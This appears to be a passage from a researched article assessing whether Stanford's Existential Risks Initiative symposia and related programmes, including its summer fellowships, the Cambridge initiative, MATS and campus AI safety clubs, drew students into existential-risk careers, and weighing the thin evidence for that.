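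The 2025 symposium took place at Stanford's Bechtel Conference Center. In-person registration was free and open to the first 180 people, more than twice the number SERI had room for in 2023. SERI planned to discuss how global risks interact with the policies meant to reduce them. It listed AI alongside climate change, biosecurity and nuclear threats. It did not publish a programme with its description, so it is unclear how much of the symposium was about AI.

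The 2026 symposium was about emerging technologies, and AI was more prominent than in the 2023 proceedings. Two of the eight main sessions in CISAC's programme had AI in the title, one on geopolitics and the other on AI's effects on society. They were given 90 of the 315 minutes planned for the main sessions, or 29%. Stuart Russell, the AI researcher advertised for the first two conferences, was to open the day with a half-hour talk on emerging technology and existential risks. With his talk included, the share is 38%. The other sessions covered weapons of mass destruction, energy and the environment, defence against biological threats (two sessions), and public attitudes to strategic risks.

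The 2026 programme also included a student poster session and stalls for student clubs over lunch. An EA Forum announcement, *2026 Stanford Existential Risks Initiative SERI Symposium*, said attendees could see student research "for the first time", which suggests the 2025 symposium had not shown any. In-person registration filled up before the event, but SERI planned to admit people who had not registered if there was room.

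## Did the conferences bring students into existential-risk work?

The conferences probably helped some students into existential-risk work, but there is no public evidence of how many. SERI has not published a follow-up of attendees, and first-hand accounts by students who attended are hard to find. The best-documented results are other programmes that people started after the 2021 meeting, and the main evidence for those is one organiser's statement.

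The supposed route from conference to career has five steps, and the evidence thins out along the way:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Hearing about the conference | SERI's public announcements |
| Attending | An organiser's total for 2021, with no separate count of students |
| Meeting a mentor or employer | SERI offered a platform for arranging meetings, but gave no count of them |
| Joining a reading group or the summer programme | The 2021 summer deadline fell three days after the conference, but there is no count of attendees who applied |
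| Taking a job | No known case of a student crediting the conference |

### One-off events and follow-up

Jeyapragasan's experience at Stanford gives some reason to doubt that a weekend conference would change many careers by itself. In *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI*, he advised student groups to favour recurring programmes over one-off talks, socials and workshops. The programmes would ideally be weekly, and organisers would expect people to attend and do the reading. Splitting one large discussion group into several small ones had also helped, and five to ten participants a quarter then said they wanted to get more involved.

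This is better evidence for small groups than for recurring programmes. The large group also met every week, and Stanford Effective Altruism had earlier held weekly discussions for a few years without gaining any new committed members. The small groups gave participants a better chance to raise their doubts and make friends with an organiser.

Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, replied to the essay that one-off talks could be powerful too if organisers followed them up with one-to-one conversations or steered people into a longer programme. He had found many good people that way in the movement's early days. He thought an organiser who failed at any one of publicity, logistics or follow-up would lose most of the value. Jeyapragasan agreed, but thought it was probably fine to follow up only with the people most likely to become highly involved.

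By Todd's standard, the 2021 conference did well on publicity, but it is unclear how well it did on follow-up. A half-hour conversation with each of 1,000 attendees would have taken one person more than 12 weeks of full-time work. SERI pointed attendees towards careers advice, and in 2022 it offered mentorship to a selected few, but it did not report how many people used either.

Jeyapragasan's own career shows how much a single event can matter. He told 80,000 Hours in a 2022 interview that he discovered effective altruism after his first year at Stanford, when he searched the web for the most impactful careers. He then stayed on the edge of the campus group for about three years, partly because its discussions intimidated him. In 2019 he went to a retreat for group organisers, but only because another Stanford member couldn't go. There he learned about grants that paid people to organise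 student groups. By 2022 he was SERI's programme director and its only full-time employee.

The retreat gave him a paid next step in a field he already cared about. A conference could do the same for a student who was interested but did not know what to do next. This is probably the most plausible way it could have changed careers.

### Attendance and effect

Attendance figures are weak evidence of whether the conferences brought students into existential-risk work. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attendees now work on existential risk. If 45 of them would have done so anyway, the conference brought in five people, but if only 10 would have, it brought in 40. To tell these cases apart, SERI would have to follow attendees for years and compare them with similar people who did not attend, such as applicants who were narrowly rejected.

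Even a careful comparison might not show whether the conference brought people into the field. Suppose that 6% of 1,000 attendees entered it, against 5% of 1,000 similar people who didn't attend. The conference would seem to have brought in 10 people, but chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. Yet 10 people would be a very good result for a free online weekend. In his essay, Jeyapragasan credited the whole Stanford group with taking about that many people from knowing little about effective altruism to being very dedicated to a career guided by it.

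The comparison group matters because the attendees were not typical students. SERI advertised on the EA Forum, where most readers already knew about existential risk, and its invitations favoured people who were already motivated to enter the field or had experience in it. Many of them might well have entered it without a conference. Stanford students also had other introductions to the subject. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours he believed that Luby and Edwards's extinction course had recently been the most popular option for a first-year requirement two years in a row.

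The summer programmes also seem to have mostly selected people who were already committed. In 2022 the organisers of programmes at Stanford, Cambridge and in Switzerland surveyed their fellows. At the start, the average fellow saw about an 80% chance of spending at least five years in work closely related to existential risk, and the figure was no higher at the end of the summer. Only 50 people completed the final survey.

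The Swiss programme deliberately admitted some newcomers. It advertised at that year's SERI conference, among other places, but most applicants new to the subject came through Swiss university newsletters. This is only one programme's experience, but it suggests that the conference was better for reaching people who already cared about existential risk than for finding new ones.

An event can also help committed people without changing their eventual career. In the 2021 report from EA Funds, Adam Gleave, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, said he expected that PhD grants had most often helped people start a PhD sooner and had rarely changed their long-run path. A student who met a mentor at the conference might likewise have started a year earlier, which would be a benefit but would not mean that the conference had recruited them.

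The same report shows that funders had better evidence about some other programmes. Oliver Habryka, another fund manager, surveyed some past participants in AI Safety Camp, where people try out AI safety research. Everyone he contacted thought the camp had been, at worst, slightly less useful than what they would otherwise have done. He also cited surveys of leading people in effective altruism, in which SPARC, a programme for talented high-school students, did well on measures of what had got them involved. Such surveys miss people who tried the field and left, but they at least cover what influenced people. The fund had relied largely on personal references to assess SERI.

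Founders Pledge recommended SERI partly as a "talent pipeline", and found it plausible that SERI could persuade students to devote all or part of their careers to existential risk. But it expected the effects to be slow, diffuse and hard to measure. An undergraduate might need many years to reach a position of influence, and SERI would be only one of many things to shape their career. These difficulties were a fair reason for having no results in 2021, but they are a weaker one now, because most undergraduates who attended that year have had time to graduate and start work, and SERI could ask them whether the conference affected their choice of career.

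### The summer programme

The most direct documented link between the conference and a longer programme is the application deadline for SERI's summer research internship. On 16 April 2021, the day before the first conference, Jeyapragasan announced in *Summer Research Internship* (2021) that SERI would accept applications until 21 April because of the conference. He did not explain further. SERI may have wanted to give attendees time to apply, or the organisers may have been too busy to read applications that weekend.

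The timing was good for students because SERI was opening its 10-week online programme to applicants worldwide for the first time, after limiting it to Stanford students in 2020. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was not running its own summer fellowship that year. Jeyapragasan estimated that SERI's programme, with about 70 places, offered a large majority of the world's internships on existential risk and longtermism that summer.

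He told 80,000 Hours that the programme existed because students who wanted to reduce existential risk had so few obvious next steps. Someone who wanted to become a software engineer, by contrast, could find standard books, interview practice and plenty of internships.

In 2022 SERI moved the programme to Berkeley, as it announced in *Launching the SERI Summer Research Fellowship* (2022), though some fellows still worked remotely. In the Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Enabling Research in X-Risk*, a student from Trinity College Dublin who helped to run the fellowship describes a three-day retreat that brought the remote researchers to Berkeley. The student had joined as an organiser because they believed that helping 30 projects would do more good than carrying out one.

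That retreat was probably worthwhile. In the 2022 survey, fellows who had worked entirely online felt able to ask about four others for a career favour and expected to keep in touch with about two. For fellows who had spent at least some time together in person, the figures were about 10 and five. Since 10 weeks online produced so few lasting contacts, a weekend online probably produced even fewer for most attendees, though it reached many more people.

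SERI's summer programme is now open only to Stanford students. The *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship* offered them an $8,000 stipend to work full time on campus in summer 2026. Someone abroad who heard about SERI through its symposium could join the summer programme in 2021 but no longer can.

### Programmes that followed the 2021 conference

The conference may have helped more students through the projects it inspired than through its own programme. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that the 2021 meeting was a big part of the inspiration for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative in Britain, and that discussions there led to a speaker series on careers in US policy.

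The Cambridge initiative, later renamed ERA, was expected to have supported more than 60 researchers through its summer fellowship by the end of summer 2023, according to nandini's *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence* (2023). If the conference caused the initiative to start even a year earlier, that could outweigh any direct effect on the conference's audience.

It is hard to say how much credit the conference deserves, since this account comes from Jeyapragasan, not the Cambridge founders. His 2021 essay had more broadly credited SERI and the decision to open its programmes to people around the world. Interested Cambridge students might also have started something similar without Stanford's example.

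New programmes were especially valuable because existing ones had far more applicants than places. In 2022 about 325 people applied for roughly 30 places at SERI, and about 650 applied for 24 at Cambridge. A conference that sent more applicants to programmes like these would mostly have changed who got in, whereas one that led somebody to start a new programme would have let more people take part.

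### MATS and the organisers' careers

The strongest evidence that SERI launched careers in AI safety comes from MATS, the alignment research programme that began under its name. SERI first ran a trial in which alignment researcher Evan Hubinger mentored all the participants, who finished by choosing an existing piece of research, explaining it more clearly and extending it. Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 to the early programme, which it described as two months of supervised research for students. By the second cohort, the programme also offered talks, workshops and the chance to meet Berkeley's alignment researchers, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*.

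MATS still used SERI's name in May 2023, when it advertised for summer staff in a post listed on the EA Forum's topic page. The programme is now independent. Its chief executive, Ryan Kidd, has a PhD in physics and previously did alignment research for SERI.

According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, MATS has supported 446 fellows over four years. About 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and about 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. But MATS looks for people who already show promise in the field, so some of them would have entered it anyway. SERI ran both MATS and the conference, but there is no sign that the conference led to MATS or supplied its scholars.

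Some of SERI's organisers went on to similar work. Oliver Zhang worked on its hackathons and summer research programmes and helped run the first round of MATS. Zhang later announced Machine Learning Safety Scholars, a paid nine-week course for undergraduates. Jeyapragasan wrote in 2021 that he thought all the core members of Stanford Effective Altruism had based their career plans mainly on the movement's ideas or on improving the long-term future.

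Organising may have done more for a student's career than attending, because organisers spent months with people who shared their goals and learned to run events and raise money. But students who volunteered for that much work were probably already the most committed, so their careers don't show what the conference did for a typical attendee.

### Paid recruitment on campus

In July 2023 the Washington Post reported that wealthy donors were recruiting students at elite universities to work on the dangers of AI. The version in the Anchorage Daily News put Open Philanthropy's spending on this talent pipeline at nearly half a billion dollars. The article mentioned SERI's conference only in passing, as an annual event, and its evidence about recruitment mostly concerned student clubs.

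AI safety clubs had appeared on about 20 American and European campuses in a year and a half. They taught students machine learning and helped them find jobs at AI start-ups and nonprofits. Open Philanthropy's fellowship was a far stronger inducement than a free conference and a copy of *The Precipice*. It paid some student leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus as much as $100,000 for their group's expenses.

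The main example was Gabriel Mukobi, who helped start Stanford AI Alignment in 2022. Mukobi had been concerned about animal welfare and at first found it hard to believe AI could wipe out humanity. He then joined the campus effective altruism club, and rapid progress in AI made the warnings seem more plausible to him. The newspaper did not say whether he had attended a SERI conference.

Mukobi planned to recruit students broadly and move the most promising ones towards careers in the field. His group ran a seminar for course credit and offered free bubble tea at a short introduction. By the time of the article, 100 students had completed its discussion programmes. This way of keeping people involved was much closer to the small groups Jeyapragasan recommended than to a conference.

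Critics told the newspaper that the AI safety movement was unscientific and fixated on one kind of catastrophe. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, said the conversation had been "hijacked". She and other AI ethicists thought the movement distracted from existing harms, such as racist mortgage algorithms and the unpaid use of artists' work. Others, including the investor Marc Andreessen, worried instead that exaggerated fears would slow AI down.

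Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that algorithmic racism deserved a robust response, but came from the same problem of AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended. He said others had given the more speculative risks too little attention, and compared them to pandemics before COVID-19. This was a good argument for starting work on those risks in 2016, when Open Philanthropy made them a priority, but it isn't an answer to the worry that large salaries for student leaders could influence what students come to believe, or at least what they are willing to say.

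SERI's two directors disagreed about AI. When they started the extinction course, Edwards expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons. He soon found that some worried more about AI becoming as intelligent as people and destroying humanity. He dismissed the idea that AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity, saying too many humans would be involved for another 20 or 30 years. He also thought the movement's online forums cut out academic experts, though he enjoyed the writing.

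Luby seemed to find the warnings more persuasive and had rearranged his AI lessons to help students see the imminent risks. He said nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be concerned. Edwards still considered climate change a bigger threat, but ChatGPT had convinced him that there should be room to think about AI safety. He said a postdoctoral fellow would soon teach alignment in Stanford's computer science department as "a regular Stanford class".
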